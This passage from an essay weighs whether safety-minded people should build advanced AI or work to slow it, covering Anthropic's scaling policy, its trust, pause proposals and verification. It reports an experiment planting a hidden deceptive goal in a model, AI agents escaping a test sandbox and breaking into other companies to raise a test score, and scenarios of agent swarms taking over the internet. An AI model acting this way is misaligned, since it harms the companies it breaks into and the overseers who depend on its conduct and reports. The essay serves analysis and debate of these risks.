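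Another problem is that the direction of very small effects is uncertain. A programme that might cut extinction risk by one in a million might also raise it by as much, for instance by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. If a donor thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, even with 10¹⁶ people at stake. The number of people strengthens the case for the programme only if the donor has reason to think it does more good than harm.

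## The view that safety-minded people should build advanced AI

The worry that safety work might speed up dangerous AI is most pressing for people at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Many effective altruists have taken jobs at these companies anyway, and a group that included several people with close ties to the movement left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They believe that cautious people can do more good by joining the industry than by staying out of it.

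### The case for taking part

The argument starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it. Karnofsky thinks that too many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects those developers would be delighted if Anthropic announced a slowdown, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring people who want to be at the frontier. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Dario Amodei calls AI an experiment and says Anthropic is trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. He also says he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

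Adherents also think that safety researchers need the best models. *Anthropic core views on AI safety* compares the problem to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People may be equally unable to tell when a much more competent system is working against them. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Anthropic concluded that theory and white papers were not enough, and that leading on safety meant building advanced models.

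The Vox reporter watched the company's researchers plan an experiment of this kind in 2023. Evan Hubinger's team wanted to give a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, one goal that its users knew about and a hidden one, to say "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers would then apply the standard training method, which rewards answers that people prefer, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, pointed out that ordinary training might simply remove it. Hubinger replied that this might only mean they hadn't tried hard enough to produce deception. The test needs a capable model, because a weak one may be too clumsy to deceive anyone for long. But this shows only that researchers need access to such a model. It follows that their employer must also train one only if outsiders would get too little access, or get it too late.

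The third part of the case is that a careful leader can set an example. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and other leading companies then published their own versions. Anthropic has also supported several state laws requiring more transparency from developers, and now wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. In an earlier statement, it argued that good governance means more scrutiny "of companies like ours". Lawmakers may find such requests more credible when they come from a company that would have to obey the rules.

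Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the remark in a critic's list of the company's questionable conduct. If several developers believe this, each has a reason to speed up, which worsens the race that made taking part seem necessary.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if an ordinary developer is first to build a very powerful system, and 6 per cent if a careful one is. If a careful company enters the race with a one in four chance of being first, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10), so entering is worthwhile only if the extra competition adds less than one percentage point. If the other developers also copy enough of the careful company's methods to cut their own risk to 9 per cent,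 the overall risk falls to 8.25 per cent, and entering is worthwhile if the extra competition adds less than 1.75 points. In this example, a company with no chance of being first but whose methods everyone copied would do as much good as one with a one in four chance and no imitators. Holders of the second-place view can reply that nobody copies a company that has fallen behind.

### What the companies promised

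OpenAI's founders used part of this argument when they announced the organization in December 2015. They said they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, but made no promise about how fast they would go. As a non-profit, they said, they would not need to earn a financial return. They warned that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used badly, so they wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

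OpenAI's 2018 charter stated that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety, and came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave it a reason to move quickly, and the charter left OpenAI to judge when its promise to stop competing applied.

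Anthropic put its mission into its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the 2021 version, under which the company would develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace this phrase with "the long-term benefit of humanity", which is closer to longtermism. The mission statement's only reference to safety is the word "responsibly", and it does not mention speed or include a promise to yield to a rival.

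The certificate has some legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Daniela Amodei says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* that this legal structure helps outsiders understand the company's intentions and "hold us accountable to them". Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, says in the same article that the structure doesn't guarantee a company will act in the public interest.

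Anthropic was more explicit when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports, and gave about 80 of the prospectus's 261 main pages to risk factors. It also warned that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if doing so reduced near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The warning leaves Anthropic free to go slowly but doesn't oblige it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also quotes the filing as describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", but the company would still have to choose between them if they conflicted.

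Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, which came out that October, has five "pillars", the first of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Davis calls this a particularly bold objective in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that AI can be "a danger in its own right" if developers don't train and deploy it carefully, and that Anthropic has a duty to make its models robustly safe. The chapter on safety ends with a complaint about delay, because the company's safeguards still block many legitimate researchers and checking who they are can take days or weeks. A month before the report came out, Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, had written publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", so he does not think it is clearly on track to meet the first pillar's goal.

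The promised beneficiary hardly changed over these 11 years. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing was the most concrete commitment about speed in any of these documents. Anthropic didn't make the same promise and relied instead on rules about particular capabilities and on a board that investors would not control.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company put its models at the time at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to act autonomously.

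While training a model, Anthropic tests it for the next level's capabilities. In the 2023 version, it promised to do so whenever the effective computing power used in training had quadrupled. It also promised to test at least every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can also improve a model. The tests check whether the model can, for example, copy itself to other computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must apply the safeguards for that level before releasing it. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must delay the release or pause training.

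In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. Evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added filters to catch dangerous biological requests and tightened its security to make the model harder to steal. It also concluded before the release that Opus 4 did not need the safeguards of the next level, ASL-4.

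This design is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks models will never help anyone make a weapon should expect the rule to impose no burden, while someone who thinks that danger is close gets a safeguard when it matters. Karnofsky spent more than a year helping to design and promote a framework of this kind before he left Open Philanthropy, as he explains in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

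But the company writes the rules, runs the tests and can change both. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete found that Anthropic had defined some capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Companies have good reasons to revise such policies, since in 2023 nobody knew much about testing models for these abilities. But a company is most tempted to revise a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own.

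### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

Anthropic's other main instrument, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to deal with that temptation. Its five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Sitting trustees choose their successors. Recent choices include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court.

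When Anthropic closed its third large funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds. The shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how this power was to grow in stages, from one of five directors to two and then three. The Trust now appoints four of seven, according to *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Reuters Breakingviews column published in Greek translation by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they can replace a majority of the board, and the new majority could dismiss him.

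Their choices so far have included prominent executives, such as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, whom they appointed in May 2025. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cites his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society. They later appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic credits with overseeing more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. These directors know how to run large organisations, and Narasimhan has taken risky products through regulatory approval, but none of the three made his career in AI safety.

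Some people doubt that the Trust could ever overrule investors. *AI Lab Watch*, a website that tracked developers' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The 2026 prospectus answers part of this objection. The seven founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that whole block, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it hard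 for a newcomer to take over quickly.

The Trust is thus better protected against investors than against its trustees' reluctance to act. The trustees depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models. They can now demand an outside review of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that they have not asked for one.

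### Why Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that investigated the organisation's basic assumptions about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 and was to join Anthropic in mid-November to help design the document that describes how Claude should behave. He published his reasons, and a long list of objections to them, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). His account is unusual because he defends joining the company while agreeing with much of what its harshest critics believe.

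He thought that Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, though he wasn't sure. The job itself attracted him partly because he expected work on AIs' instructions to matter, though he grants that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that disobey them, which better instructions don't help with. An AI could cause a catastrophe by faithfully following bad instructions, as happened when King Midas's wish was granted, and what developers write may affect how well they can get AIs to obey. Clear public rules might also make it harder for someone to misuse an AI to seize power. He had also written about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see how it worked in practice.

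Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He judges that its part in speeding up the race is outweighed by the useful things that a frontier developer can do and few others can. These include safety research on the newest models, demonstrations of alarming behaviour, support for the right regulations and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time". He does not think that whether someone should work there depends entirely on this judgement. A person who joins an organisation usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But someone's own work there can do enough good to outweigh that harm, and he believes this is true of some safety researchers at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

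Another objection is that safety-minded people should concentrate on stopping AI development from outside the AI companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks people also need to learn how to make AI safe, which is the work most proposals for a pause would buy time for. He adds that companies can help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. He calls the concern real and accepts that he is making it worse.

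He took some precautions against losing his independence. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to leave if he could no longer write as he wished. He accepted shares in Anthropic for the time being and acknowledged that they might bias him.

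Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the technology has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could be the cause. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also believes no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs work out how to make it safe, quickly and under commercial pressure, when people may not be able to check their work. He doesn't think better medicine or faster growth justifies this risk today. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway.

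The argument depends mostly on the last of these claims. If governments could reliably stop everyone, Carlsmith would want them to stop Anthropic too. Because they can't yet, he would rather have Anthropic in the race than not, though he thinks it may at some point be right for the company to drop out alone. He wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. This considerably weakens the case for taking part. If Anthropic can't be expected to make very expensive sacrifices, most of the good it does will have to come from safety measures it can afford.

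### Karnofsky's case for cheap safety

Karnofsky has built his strategy around such measures. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he wants companies to take more and more steps that reduce risk but "don't slow them down". He has a low opinion of the competition, and reasons that a developer that doesn't believe in the risks won't accept a safeguard that delays it by six months, but might accept one that already works and takes little time or money. A frontier company can develop such safeguards, test them on its own products and show others that they are practical.

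In 2012 Karnofsky wanted to stop reckless developers from launching unsafe agents. He still doubts they will be cautious, but he now looks for measures they might take anyway. In the invented example above, small improvements across the industry did almost as much good as the careful company's chance of being first.

This works well for filters, security and better tests, which a company can add while it continues to train new models, but badly if the main danger is a research problem that takes longer to solve than the race allows. A company could adopt every cheap safeguard and still build a system that nobody knew how to control. Critics quoted by Transformer also see motivated reasoning, because the argument supports what an AI company would want to do anyway. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but cheap safeguards would be worth having even if his motives were bad.

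The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky what capabilities a model would need before Anthropic should halt. Karnofsky's answer, reproduced in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, was that he personally wouldn't set the limit by capability. He saw no good reason to pause over even an extremely capable AI if there was strong enough evidence that it wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm. If it could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop building and do safety research instead.

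The difficult case is an AI that might be able to take over and might want to. Karnofsky's decision would then depend on what a pause could achieve. He would favour pausing if other companies would stop too or governments would respond with serious regulation, but not if everyone would laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. Under the 2023 policy, a test result alone could oblige Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals did. Karnofsky's approach instead requires the company to guess how rivals and politicians would react, often when stopping would be very expensive.

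## The view that development should be slowed or stopped

Karnofsky would let Anthropic judge whether the benefits of a pause outweighed its drawbacks. Other people who share his fears want the whole industry to slow down or stop, ideally under rules that no company can waive. They think developers are increasing AI's capabilities faster than anyone is learning to control it.

Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn how to align a superintelligence, but developers can build one in three. Hiring more safety researchers would shorten the research, but perhaps not by much if each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. The only other remedy is to slow development. Nobody knows the real figures, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that the work is far from finished.

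### How far to slow down

The mildest proposal came from Dario Amodei and others in 2026. Companies would keep training better models but spend longer testing and correcting each one, and outside evaluators would check that they did.

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, proposes a treaty to pause all training of more powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. It is hard to say what would count as proof, and the pause would become permanent if nobody ever found any.

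The campaign draws few people to its protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, where the founder of PauseAI's US branch spoke. In April, police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

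Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to enforce an international halt to development. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose the systems' goals. They believe a superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would have reason to get rid of people, and that people would have no chance to try again. They want governments to put all the chips capable of training dangerous models under international monitoring. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, they think other countries should destroy it, even at the risk of war.

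People's preferences among these proposals depend largely on what they think researchers could do with more time. Someone who thinks today's methods would probably work if researchers applied them more carefully has little reason to support more than a slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares think the methods are hopeless, so they believe a delay of a year or two would only postpone the disaster.

### Grace's essay and the 2023 letter

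For years, most effective altruists who worried about AI made little effort to slow it down. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of the technology, asked why in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). People around her had dismissed the idea because it would require too many people to cooperate, alienate the AI researchers whose help they wanted, or let someone less careful take the lead. Grace found it odd that people who had hoped to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness considered coordination too ambitious.

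Grace pointed out that societies often hold back technologies that would be useful to somebody. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and human cloning and geoengineering have both moved much more slowly than they could have. The parallels are imperfect, since cloning and geoengineering offer their first developers less money and military power than AI does. But she also questioned whether a race to build AI is worth winning, since a winner whose machine kills everyone is no better off than the loser.

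In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk also signed, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. No leading developer paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, and he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down such work worldwide and indefinitely.

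### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that some sceptics saw its warnings as business strategy. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

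A week later, employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it after one day (Nolan, 2026), and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival.

The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes it. Headlines described the letter as a call for a slowdown, but these tools would only make one possible, without committing anyone to it. OpenAI supported the idea as a company, but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future",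 according to a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, suggested a temporary ban on making AI models more capable, though he did not think existing models could cause extinction. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how high the stakes were, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon called that "a hubristic gamble that should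 not be launched from a private company's Slack".

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, forfeiting his shares, none of which had vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports. His complaint was about what the pressure to win would do later. His account is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, but stronger evidence of what its staff believe, because Hubinger publicly confirmed that part the same week and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

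Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

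Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because nobody could have used the time a pause would have given. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he believes that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause later follows the same logic, but developers would have to pause just when their models have become most profitable.

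He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could independently check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

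Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a campaign group, had already objected on similar grounds to an earlier policy essay by Amodei, arguing that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its release.

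### The fourteen-day rule

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had forced the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

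Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that its researchers must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait would give people time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one.

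Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was nearly speechless at how short this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working during each wait, using older models and their own ideas.

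So the law might achieve roughly what Amodei hopes, but Anthropic's own rule clearly can't. His defence is that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even though Hassabis had supported the call to slow down.

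### How outsiders could check a slowdown

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and very few factories can make them. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory, register large groups of them and visit the data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest setting the limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Anyone who owned more would have to accept monitoring.

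Eight such chips can do about 3 × 10¹⁵ useful training operations a second, or 10²³ a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take eight chips about 200 years. But Epoch also found that the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled every year up to 2023. If that rate continued, after five years the same eight chips could do the job in ten months (200 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.8 years). Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban publishing research on more efficient methods. Such research is much harder to police than a building full of chips.

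Evaluators can check things that a count of chips can't show, such as whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day rule. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside some banks. In October Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has ties to effective altruism. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

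This is real access, though less than Amodei's essay seemed to promise. Other evaluators have even less. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. The companies also choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the six than not, but he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades.

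A treaty would have to solve the same problem between states. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used, and those records could reveal commercial and military secrets. Anthropic and METR argued over what METR could publish even though both wanted the arrangement to work, and the United States and China would trust each other far less. Better tools would help, and Mowshowitz's *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another.

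### Rivals who carry on

Opponents of a slowdown most often object that China might not join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts this as an objection to stopping development entirely, and calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

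Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore last about a year at most before China caught up, and the extra year or two that he hopes for would probably use up the whole lead. He wants to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by preventing it from stealing American models or copying their abilities, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. These measures protect the lead but make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Mowshowitz is less worried, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own.

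Grace argued that the decision to race a rival who won't stop also depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a government scores winning safely at 100 and extinction at 0. It expects a 30 per cent chance of extinction if both countries race, with equal chances of winning, and 15 per cent if it drops out and its rival carries on at a calmer pace. If it scores living under the rival's lead at 80, racing is worth 63 (0.7 × 90, the average of 100 and 80) and dropping out is worth 68 (0.85 × 80), so it should drop out even though its rival won't. If it scores the rival's lead at 50, racing is worth 52.5 and dropping out 42.5, so it should race. People who disagree about whether to race China may therefore differ on the danger of AI, the danger of a Chinese lead, or how much calmer a rival would be without competition.

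The same question divides people who agree that the danger is extreme. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among rationalists and effective altruists, supports working for a global pause. But he opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), whose supporters want careful companies, employees and countries to stop whether or not anyone else does. As Mowshowitz summarizes his reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on having people inside the companies who take alignment seriously. If they all left, they would help the campaign for a pause a little but make its failure much more dangerous.

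Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that resignations like Coxon's clearly do raise the alarm. Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Alexander's argument is persuasive for safety researchers, whose work might help whoever builds the first superintelligence, but less so for someone in Coxon's old job, who makes the models more capable.

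A pause that included China would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but not his other two objections. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support such a pause. If he still wouldn't, the real disagreement is about whether companies can make superintelligence safe while they keep building it.

### Stored-up computing power

If companies stop training during a pause but keep buying chips, the first model after the pause might also be far more powerful than the last one before it. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, roughly the recent rate. After a two-year pause, a company could train its next model with 16 times as much computing power, and researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Six weeks of the same growth adds only about 17 per cent, so the objection barely applies to what Anthropic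 has done.

Even after the longer pause, the new model would use no more computing power than a company would have had by that date anyway, and safety researchers would have had two more years to study existing models. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. Regulators could limit the chips themselves, or let training runs grow only in small steps after the pause, but only if they were still in charge. The worst case is a pause that collapses, with every developer rushing to use its stockpiled chips before the others do.

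### Who controls the brakes

Enforcing a slowdown gives power to whoever does it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier developers to protect the companies that can afford the most lawyers.

Amodei's proposals partly address this concern. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and officials could block a model only through set procedures. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. None of this guarantees that officials would use their powers well, particularly if the government wanted the most capable models for itself. But a few companies already hold a great deal of unaccountable power over the technology,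 and a race would give the winner even more.

An international halt would stop anyone from gaining the power that a superintelligence might give its owner. But its enforcers would need more intrusive powers, including the right to inspect data centres everywhere and, as a last resort, to bomb them. A limit of eight chips would affect few private individuals today, since eight of the best chips of 2024 cost more than $200,000. The ban on publishing research would restrict far more people, because anyone can have an idea for training AI more efficiently. Governments would also have to enforce the ban more strictly as each new idea made a small number of chips more dangerous.

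## The view that survival is too narrow a goal

A slowdown could prevent extinction and still leave humanity with a poor future, for instance under a dictator whom AI had made impossible to overthrow. Some effective altruists therefore think the movement focuses too much on survival. MacAskill wants more work on how good the future will be if humanity survives. Others think the movement already gives too much attention to AI work of any kind, and want it to give more to poverty and animals.

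### Survival multiplied by value

In August 2025, the research group Forethought published "Better Futures", a series of essays by MacAskill. The first, *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, S and F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. F is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

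MacAskill's estimates are roughly an S above 80 per cent and an F below 10 per cent. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best attainable. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without reducing the risk would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

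The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows of the table are MacAskill's examples, the fourth is for someone who thinks a surviving humanity would do nearly as well as it could, and the fifth is for someone who expects AI to take over.

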